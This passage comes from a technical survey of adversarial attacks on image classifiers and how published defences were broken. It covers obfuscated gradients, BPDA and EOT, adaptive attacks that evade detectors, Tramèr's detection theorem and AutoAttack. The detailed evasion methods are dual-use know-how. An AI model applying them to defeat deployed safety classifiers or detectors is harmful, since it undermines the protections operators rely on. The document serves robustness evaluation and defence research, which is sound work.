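| The output of a network trained to recognise adversarial examples | An extra "adversarial" class; a separate detector that sees the image; a detector that sees the classifier's inner layers |
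| Principal components, the directions in which the data vary most | Components of the image; a classifier limited to the leading components; components of the inner layers |
| How the input compares statistically with normal images | A test on whole sets of images; a density estimate for a single image |
| Whether the label survives a disturbance | Randomly switching off parts of the network; blurring the image |

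They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A **zero-knowledge** attacker targets the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. This is a non-adaptive attack.
- A **perfect-knowledge** attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and designs an attack to fool it and the classifier together.
- A **limited-knowledge** attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a stand-in and relies on transfer.

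Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten methods did much worse than their inventors had believed, mainly because the original tests used weaker attacks. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

The extra "adversarial" class shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that this method either caught over 80% of adversarial examples or forced the attacker to make changes more than 150% larger. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it for MNIST, it caught 98.5% of examples from a zero-knowledge attacker. They then attacked the network with the extra class and succeeded every time, while the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. With limited knowledge, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

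One of the detectors based on principal components depended on a quirk of MNIST. The pixels around the edge of a digit image are nearly always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the difference between clean and adversarial images did not appear.

### Adding the detector to the attack

The density detector, which researchers call kernel density estimation, illustrates the general method of attack. Let h(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer for image x. If the network labels x as class t, the detector compares h(x) with the same output for the training images s in that class:

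D(x) = average over s of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ),

where σ sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar. D is high when the image resembles normal members of the class inside the network, and the detector rejects any image for which D falls below a threshold.

An adversarial example must now get the wrong label and also have a high D. Carlini and Wagner wrote the second requirement as another loss,

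g(x′) = max( −log D(x′) − m, 0 ),

where m is the median of −log D over the training images. This loss is zero when the altered image looks at least as typical as half of the training images. They then minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( f(x′) + g(x′) ).

In practice, they first found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught, and then used gradient descent on the full expression to make it look normal to the detector. The attack worked on MNIST, but the average ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against adversarial examples that weren't designed to evade it, 80% of which had a higher D than the original images.

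The detector that was hardest to evade on CIFAR-10 runs the same image through the network about 30 times, randomly switching off different units each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the problem to the attack's loss, which depended on probabilities and so varied too much in size for any single value of c to work.

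Their second attempt sampled several versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for one change that fooled all of them. It succeeded 98% of the time. The average ℓ2 change rose to 3.68 on MNIST, slightly less than it took to fool the density detector, and to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the usual figure but still imperceptible. One change could fool nearly every random version of the network, unlike in the game with classifiers A and B, so hiding the draw gave much less protection.

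### Turning a detector into a classifier

These attacks broke particular detectors and left open whether a better one might work. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a result about all detectors that judge a single image. Such a detector is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version of x altered by at most ε.

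Suppose a detector has an error rate of α on clean images and fails to be robust on a share β of them, within budget ε. Tramèr's theorem states that one can build from it a classifier that never rejects anything, has a clean error rate of at most α, and has an error rate of at most β under attacks within ε/2. The classifier handles a possibly altered image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
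2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on an original image x, and x̂ is an altered version within ε/2 of x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. The detector accepted that image, so it must have labelled it correctly. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

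The budget halves because the attacker's change and the classifier's search each use up half of it. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

The search makes the classifier impractical, because a neural network's output can vary in complicated ways across the images within ε/2, and no known efficient method is sure to find one the detector accepts. But the construction uses the finished detector unchanged and needs no extra training data. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust within ε/2 yields an equally slow detector robust within ε, though this detector may reject more clean images.

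Researchers can use the theorem to check detector claims against the better-studied record of robust classifiers. One CIFAR-10 detector's published results implied 75% robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. If that were right, a slow classifier would exist with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. None of their papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

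The theorem doesn't prove the detector claims false, because a classifier with unlimited time might really be that much better. The task built from a cryptographic generator shows that extra computation can matter a great deal. Tramèr accepts that the question is open, but thinks robustness on natural images is more likely to be limited by data than by computation, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones. The theorem therefore makes the detector claims much harder to believe unless the detectors have withstood a strong adaptive attack.

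The proof relies on a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the size of the block of pixels it covers, lacks this property, so the theorem does not cover patches. It also does not apply to detectors that check a series of queries for signs of an attack.

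## Nine conference defences of 2018 and hidden gradients

Defensive distillation left attackers with gradients of zero, and many later defences had a similar fault. In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defences against adversarial examples. Nine of them claimed, without proof, to withstand a white-box attacker, and Athalye and colleagues examined all nine. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they spoiled the gradient an attacker would follow but left the adversarial examples in place. New attacks cut the accuracy of six of the seven to below 10%, and the seventh's to 55%.

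In a talk about the study, Athalye and colleagues estimated that evaluation filled about half the space in most of the defence papers.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Shattered gradients come from a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Another paper proposed five input transformations, including JPEG compression and "quilting", which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. A third used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network. LID has a gradient, but it is misleading because it is based on the distances to the current neighbours, and other images become the nearest ones as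 the attacker alters the input.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomly switched off units in every layer of a network, keeping the more active ones more often. They drew on game theory and treated this pruning as a mixed strategy for the defender. Another defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Both defences give the attacker a different gradient on every run, so a step that works against one random draw may fail against the next.

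Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. Backpropagation multiplies together one rate of change per step. If a defence has 1,000 steps and each rate is 0.9, the product is about 10^(−46), and if each rate is 1.1, it is about 10^41. Two of the defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, had such long computations. Each used a generative model, a network that has learned what typical images look like, to replace the input with a similar but more typical image before classifying it.

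### Replacing a step on the backward pass

Backpropagation runs the network forward to get its output, then works backward from the output to the pixels to get the gradient. Athalye and colleagues' attack on shattered gradients, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence forward but swaps the troublesome step for a smooth substitute on the way back. Many defences clean up the image with some function g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing, which gives it a derivative of 1:

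∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, calculated at the point g(x).

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the defence rounds each to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The classifier's score is 0.5 − 2a + 3b, where a and b are the rounded values, and a positive score means "cat". The image is (0.45, 0.15), and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

The true gradient is zero. Lowering 0.15 to 0.149, for instance, has no effect because both round to 0.25. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and gets a gradient of (−2, 3), so the attacker raises the first value and lowers the second. With steps of 0.02, the attack goes as follows.

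| Step | Image | After rounding | Score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.47, 0.13 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.49, 0.11 | 0.5, 0 | −0.50 | −0.15 |

The first step has no visible effect. The second moves the darker pixel past the point where it rounds to 0, and the classifier's label changes from cat to dog.

The last column shows why the attacker keeps the real rounding on the forward pass. Without it, the score turns negative after one step, and an attacker who stopped there would have an image that the defended classifier still labels "cat". Athalye and colleagues found the same problem on real defences, where using the substitute on both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and worked far less well against thermometer encoding.

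Athalye and colleagues broke JPEG compression, quilting and PixelDefend just by treating the step as if it did nothing. Thermometer encoding changes the format of the input, so they substituted smooth ramps for its sudden jumps from 0 to 1. They needed neither method for LID. They ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong by a wide margin, and LID passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

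### Averaging over the randomness

For a randomised defence, the attacker wants a change that works on most draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore follows the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ],

where t is the random transformation and E is the average over its draws. The attacker estimates the right-hand side by sampling a few draws at every step. For activation pruning, Athalye and colleagues found ten draws sufficient.

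"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which introduced the random-resizing defence, had reported something close to this, with attacks built against a small fixed set of resizing patterns. The strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. The paper called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". The defence resizes an image to one of 32 sizes and then places it somewhere in a 331×331 frame, which makes 12,528 combinations. An attacker using EOT doesn't have to try them all, because drawing a fresh sample at each step keeps the attack from fitting only a few patterns. Accuracy fell to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

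### Changing variables

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into an image of a digit. To classify an image x, the defence searches by gradient descent for the code whose image is closest to x, then classifies that image instead. Differentiating through the whole search makes the gradient unreliable.

The attacker can avoid the search by choosing the code directly and minimising

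‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer. The gradient then passes through the generator only once. The altered image is already one that the generator can produce, so a perfect search would return it unchanged. On that assumption the attack always succeeded, with changes 1.46 times as large as an undefended network required.

But Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect. It returned slightly different images, which made the attack fail and so gave the defence some protection. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, which cut accuracy to 55%.

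### Claimed and remaining accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent. Most budgets are ℓ∞ limits, and 0.031 is about 8/255. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Defence | Data | Budget | Claimed | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80 | 20 |
| LID | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | No claim | 5 |
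| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.007 (root mean square) | Over 60 | 1 |
| Activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | about 0.015 | 77 | 9 |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 0.031 | 33 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 4.0 (ℓ2) | 96 | 55 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | About the same | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | About the same | 15 |

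The accuracy claimed for input transformations comes from a test with a larger budget than the attack used, so the true gap is wider than the table shows. At a budget of 0.031, the accuracy of activation pruning also fell to 0%.

Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly. Even for that, they had to allow a large change to each image, slightly above the average change needed to evade the density detector on MNIST.

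Two of the nine defences withstood attack, and both trained the network on adversarial examples. Adding a second defence to this training did not help. PixelDefend made Mądry and colleagues' network no more robust, and the thermometer network with adversarial training had 20% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for theirs. The thermometer network had been trained against an attack too weak to find the worst changes to an image.

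### Signs of a hidden gradient

Athalye and colleagues suggest several checks that can expose obfuscated gradients. Each tests for a result that would be impossible if the attack were finding the worst change within the budget.

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can do anything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack.
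- **An attack with no budget limit sometimes fails.** With unlimited changes the attacker can turn any image into one from another class, so the success rate should be 100%.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** Random noise is a very inefficient attack. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 tries around each image.
- **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.

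Some of these signs had already been published. Adversarial examples made on another network cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Dhillon and colleagues reported 76.7% accuracy against an iterative attack on their own defence, but 50.8% against examples made on the same network without the defence. They said this was because iterative attacks on the defended network were noisier and took much more computation. That is true, but it also means the 76.7% reflected the difficulty of the attack as much as the strength of the defence. An attack on Defense-GAN with no limit on how much it could change the input fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time.

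Black-box attacks can succeed where gradients fail because they compare outputs at points some distance apart. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses an attack that nudges every pixel value up or down at random, reverses all the nudges, and estimates the slope from the difference between the two outputs. In the rounding example, nudges of 0.03 move the second value to 0.18 and 0.12, which round to 0.25 and 0. The scores differ by 0.75, so the attacker finds a slope where the exact derivative is zero.

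Black-box attacks still sometimes outperform white-box attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change only a few pixels. On models trained to resist such changes, a white-box gradient attack failed on 75–84% of the images, while a black-box random search failed on 35–61%. On one ImageNet model the gradient attack did better, failing on 30.5% of the images compared with 40.3% for the random search.

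A defence that shows none of the signs may still be hiding its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. Their counterexample was parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, one version raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

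Athalye and colleagues claimed that every defence they knew of with obfuscated gradients failed at least one of the checks, but not that the checks would catch every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) raises a different objection, that the checks mostly give yes-or-no results and show little about how badly a defence distorts the gradient. It proposes graded measures instead.

### Objections and a correction

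Athalye and colleagues sent their results to the teams whose defences they had tested, and some objected. Ma and colleagues, who proposed LID, said they had never meant it as a defence, only as a way to study adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues accepted this but tested LID anyway, because readers might reasonably want to use it as a defence. LID's failure therefore doesn't refute any claim of robustness, but it casts doubt on whether adversarial examples in general have a high LID.

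"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" suggested that quilting might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it worked. The talk's general answer was that a threat model must assume the attacker has read the paper. This doesn't settle whether some details of the quilting, such as the patches it draws on, could serve as a secret key, and the study did not test that.

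Other researchers had dismissed certain attacks as too slow. Athalye and colleagues replied that a defence does not become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. They would count running time as security only if the attacker's work could be shown to grow exponentially faster than the defender's.

The most serious correction concerned activation pruning. Athalye and colleagues had written that Dhillon and colleagues tested this defence only with one-step attacks, but Dhillon and colleagues' paper includes an iterative attack. Athalye and colleagues had also attacked a copy of the defence that contained a mistake. Dhillon, the defence's lead author, and Carlini, one of its attackers, published a correction together, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020).

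The original defence averages its output over many random runs, but the copy left this out, which lowered its accuracy on clean inputs. To recover that accuracy, Carlini had made the copy switch off fewer units than it should have, which weakened the defence. Against a correct version, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

Dhillon and Carlini then went back to the warning signs. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network produced the chosen label 70% of the time, so a black-box method was again outperforming a white-box one. They therefore used BPDA, keeping the random pruning on the forward pass and removing it on the backward pass. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell to 0.1%.

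The defence was therefore as weak as the 2018 study had concluded, but the study's evidence had not shown it. The two authors say the mistake was found because the code for both papers was public. They also warn that BPDA does not help in every case, because it uses an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack worse.

### Later attacks on the same defences

In the talk, Athalye and colleagues had challenged other researchers to break Defense-GAN. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues did so in the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* by combining the change of variables with EOT. They again searched over codes, but added random noise to the generated image at each step so that the attack would still work when the defence's search returned a slightly different image. Accuracy fell from 55% to 3% under the same budget, or to 5% with Defense-GAN's recommended settings.

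In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) tried a single black-box attack on 13 defences, seven of them from the ICLR study. The attack samples 300 possible changes to an image at a time from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts the distribution towards those that come closest to fooling the network. It fooled six of the seven on more than 96% of the images they had classified correctly, although Li and colleagues used the faulty copy of activation pruning.

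One of the six was cascade adversarial training, which was not among the defences broken in 2018. The new attack succeeded on 97.7% of the images the defence had classified correctly, leaving its accuracy under 2%, compared with 15% in the earlier study. A black-box attack had again done better than a white-box one, so this defence may also have been hiding some of its gradients.

Li and colleagues adjusted their attack's settings for the harder cases, but did not design a new attack for each defence. Anyone with a strong enough general attack could therefore have gained much of what Athalye and colleagues gained by moving second, and the original tests had failed partly because they used weak attacks. The exception was Mądry and colleagues' network, which kept about 45% accuracy under the new attack, close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues had found.

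## Thirteen defences that had tested themselves, 2020

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually tried to break it themselves before publishing. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether this testing had made defences stronger, they examined thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Researchers had claimed that each could withstand a white-box attacker, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen.

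Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that each illustrated a different idea, and took only one when two seemed likely to fail for the same reason. They chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result. But the sample wasn't random, so we can't infer from thirteen failures out of thirteen how often published defences fail. Their paper lists three defence papers with no adaptive attack, so "nearly all" slightly overstates how many had one. They sent their results to the designers before publication, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

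The attacks needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues started each one with something close to plain gradient descent and added to it only when that failed, because a simple attack is easier to debug. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried.

### Six recurring themes

Besides simplicity, they drew six pieces of advice from the thirteen cases:

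- Attack the whole defence. One defence compressed each image before classifying it, and its designers tested it with adversarial examples made for a network without the compression. Once the attack took the compression into account, it had to change no more pixels than on an undefended network.
- Find the part that matters. One classifier added up four terms for each class, but only one of them differed much between classes. PGD on that term alone cut accuracy to below 5%.
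- Choose an objective that suits the defence. Another network assigned each class a fixed target point and output the class whose point was nearest. The attack moved the image's features straight towards each wrong point in turn.
- Use a consistent loss, meaning one that rises only when the attack gets stronger.
- Try different ways of optimising. Against one group of networks, the designers had run PGD for ten small steps, which left 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%.
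- When combining a defence with adversarial training, train against a strong attack. Otherwise the combination may be weaker than adversarial training alone.

These are rules of thumb, and an attack can succeed without following all of them. EMPIR, a defence, takes a majority vote of three networks, and an attack on the average of their probabilities broke it even though that loss is not consistent. One very confident network can pull the average towards a wrong class while the other two still vote against it.

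### k-Winners-Take-All

Each layer of a neural network normally passes its values through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the others alone. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that keeps only the k largest values in the layer:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise.

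Suppose a layer produces the values 1.20 and 1.19, and the next layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −2. ReLU keeps both values, so the total is 0.02. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 1.21, the total becomes −0.02. With k = 1, the layer keeps only the larger value, so the same change moves the total from 2.40 to −2.42.

Between such jumps the network is linear and has an exact gradient, but that gradient does not show where the next jump is. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction, and it jumped between levels even though they changed the input by at most 0.1%. The defender can still train the network because, as Xiao and colleagues argue, jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image does.

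Xiao and colleagues designed their defence to destroy the gradient, and they knew about the attacks of 2018. They argued that BPDA would fail because the attacker would need a smooth substitute in every layer, and the errors would build up. They also looked for one of the warning signs, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and did not find it. But their black-box tests relied on transfer from other networks. Transfer is often weak, even between networks of the same design, because they can learn different internal representations. An attack that queried the defended network directly would have been a better check.

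Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, where the designers had used 20 to 40. It found some adversarial examples, seemingly by luck, while the loss swung up and down. They therefore estimated the slope over a wider region from pairs of opposite random changes, much as Uesato and colleagues had done in 2018. In its standard form, the estimate is

g = 1/(2nσ²) · Σᵢ δᵢ · [ L(x + δᵢ) − L(x − δᵢ) ],

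where each δᵢ is a random change drawn from a bell curve of width σ, and n is the number of pairs. (The formula printed in their paper averages gradients instead, but they describe the attack as a black-box one that uses finite differences.) They set σ to 8/255 and used 20,000 altered copies for each of 100 steps, or two million per image.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0% from the 13.1% that Xiao and colleagues had reported. With adversarial training, it fell from 50.7% to 0.16%. An adversarially trained network with ReLU had kept 43.6% accuracy in the designers' tests, so the new activation function removed nearly all the protection that this training normally gives. This is probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

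### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on how an image's scores change under random noise. They had noticed that noise tends to push an ordinary adversarial example back towards its correct class. If the network labels image x as class y, the detector calculates for every other class i

Dᵢ(x) = [ z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) ] − E[ z_y(x + η) − zᵢ(x + η) ],

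where z is a class's score before the softmax, η is the noise and E is the average over many draws of it. In words, Dᵢ is the amount by which noise shrinks the winning class's lead over class i. The detector rejects the image if any of these drops exceeds a threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD examples and wrongly rejected only 0.2% of clean images. Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They used EOT, averaging the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the model would still give the wrong label when noise was added. The detector still caught 71.4% of these examples, although it now rejected 4.5% of clean images. They also tried an attack that computed gradients through the detector, but it worked less well.

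The table shows why these attacks failed, using made-up numbers and a threshold of 3.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 4 | 1 | Accepts |
| Smallest change that alters the label | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Rejects |
| PGD | 30 | 15 | 15 | Rejects |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 33 | 7 | Rejects |
| Scores copied from an unaltered image | 5 | 4 | 1 | Accepts |

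An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops at the decision boundary, where noise easily undoes it. PGD makes the network far more confident in the wrong label than it is about ordinary images, which gives that label a large lead that noise can shrink. EOT helps the wrong label survive the noise, but PGD still drives the confidence up.

Raising the loss in the designers' test could therefore make detection more likely, which means the loss was not consistent. The gradients weren't hidden, so an attacker could follow them, but even a perfect optimiser that found the highest loss might have produced an image the detector would reject.

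Tramèr and colleagues chose an unaltered image xₜ from another class and used PGD to copy its scores, minimising

‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖².

The detector caught 17% of the resulting images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they combined this new goal with EOT, the detector caught none and the classifier got every image wrong. Roth and colleagues had handled the noise correctly but pursued the wrong goal. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether the attack would still work if the defender started from an adversarially trained classifier, since it is hard to make such a network's scores match those of another image.

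A defence called asymmetrical adversarial training gives a simpler example of an inconsistent loss. It trains one detector for each class and outputs the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class, "cat", scores 5 and "dog" scores 2, an attacker who raises both by 4 increases the loss from 2 to 6, but the output is still "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead increased the gap between the score of a chosen wrong class and the highest score among the other classes, and tried every wrong class in turn. They had expected this defence to survive, since its designers seemed to have done everything right.

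### The other defences

The table covers the remaining eleven. Percentages are accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, unless it says otherwise.

| Defence | What it does | Earlier result | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier | Scores classes with generative models and rejects unusual outputs | Above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses MNIST digits before classifying them | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Changing 14.8 pixels (median) is enough |
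| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Gives each class a fixed target point | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each split the classes into two groups | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they score the wrong classes | 48% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% |
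| Temporal dependency | Checks that a speech recogniser transcribes part of a recording consistently | Some attacks failed even with no limit | Always fooled, with changes 12% larger than without the defence |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the scores | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35%, or 50% with adversarial training | 15%, or 32% |
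| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one detector per class, alone or with an ordinary classifier | 55% alone, 30% with a classifier | 37% alone, 11% with a classifier |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Rejects images whose labels change too easily under noise or too slowly under attack | Attack succeeded 32% of the time in one test | 0%, with no detections |

Three of these defences kept more than 30% accuracy in at least one version, and all three involved adversarial training. None improved much on adversarial training alone. Mixup inference scored 1.4 points higher than the same network without the defence, and the other two did worse than standard adversarial training.

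### Why designers' own tests were too weak

Most of the designers had also moved second, since they attacked a finished defence whose workings they knew, but their replies were poor.

Many designers borrowed an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame the papers on attacks, which usually present the successful version without the failed attempts and reasoning that led to it. Other designers built attacks too complicated to work. "Turning a weakness into a strength" added four losses together with little control over their relative importance. Its version of PGD also left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient, so the attack made almost no progress when the gradient was tiny.

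Such mistakes are easy to miss because a broken attack and a strong defence both produce high accuracy. The defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey, so a classifier with ten balanced classes should get at most about 10% right. Its designers nevertheless cited the graph containing this result, which showed accuracy falling as the budget grew, as evidence that their defence did not depend on hidden gradients.

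In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, while the defender has to show that no attack would find any. Zimmermann and colleagues think a reviewer should be able to reject a claim by pointing to a flaw in the evaluation, without having to break the defence.

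To find such flaws, they plant adversarial examples and check whether the designer's attack discovers them:

1. Take an image and generate random variations of it, some well inside the budget and some right at its limit.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups of variations. The ones at the limit are now adversarial examples by construction.
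4. Run the designer's original attack on this modified network.

If the attack finds nothing, it is too weak to support a claim about the original network. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find. For detectors, they add a reversed test in which the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary test but should fail this one.

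Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, a different set from the thirteen of 2020. For eleven of them, the original attacks failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. Passing does not prove that an evaluation is good, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

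Other researchers have tried to automate the debugging. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer six indicators that flag common problems while an attack is running. But Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, still found many evaluations that relied on unverified attack code or gave competing attacks unequal amounts of computation.

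### AutoAttack

If designers can't be relied on to build good attacks, one solution is to give them all the same strong one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget, which let them explore widely. At set checkpoints they halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and continue from the best image so far. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a new one, the difference of logits ratio, whose basic form is

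DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where y is the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 5 and 2, the loss is −5/8. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −5/8, so the inflated scores that protected defensive distillation have no effect on it. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

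The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that needs no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that make no random choices. It found lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, and its figure for the other was 0.03 percentage points higher. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. One MNIST model's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. The other 36 published figures were within 10 points of AutoAttack's, and accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47% to 44%. Many designers had therefore measured their defences fairly well, especially those who used some form of adversarial training.

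Using a variety of attacks made a large difference. Against the network that gives each class a target point, PGD with the ordinary loss left accuracy at 89.5%, while PGD with the new loss reduced it to 0%. AutoAttack broke that defence without being tailored to it.

### What a fixed attack cannot do

AutoAttack had less success with k-Winners-Take-All. Croce and Hein tested a different network design from the one Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and AutoAttack left it with 18.5% accuracy. Square Attack caused most of the drop, while FAB made no progress. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack for longer with several restarts, accuracy fell to 8%, so its run within AutoAttack had been too short.

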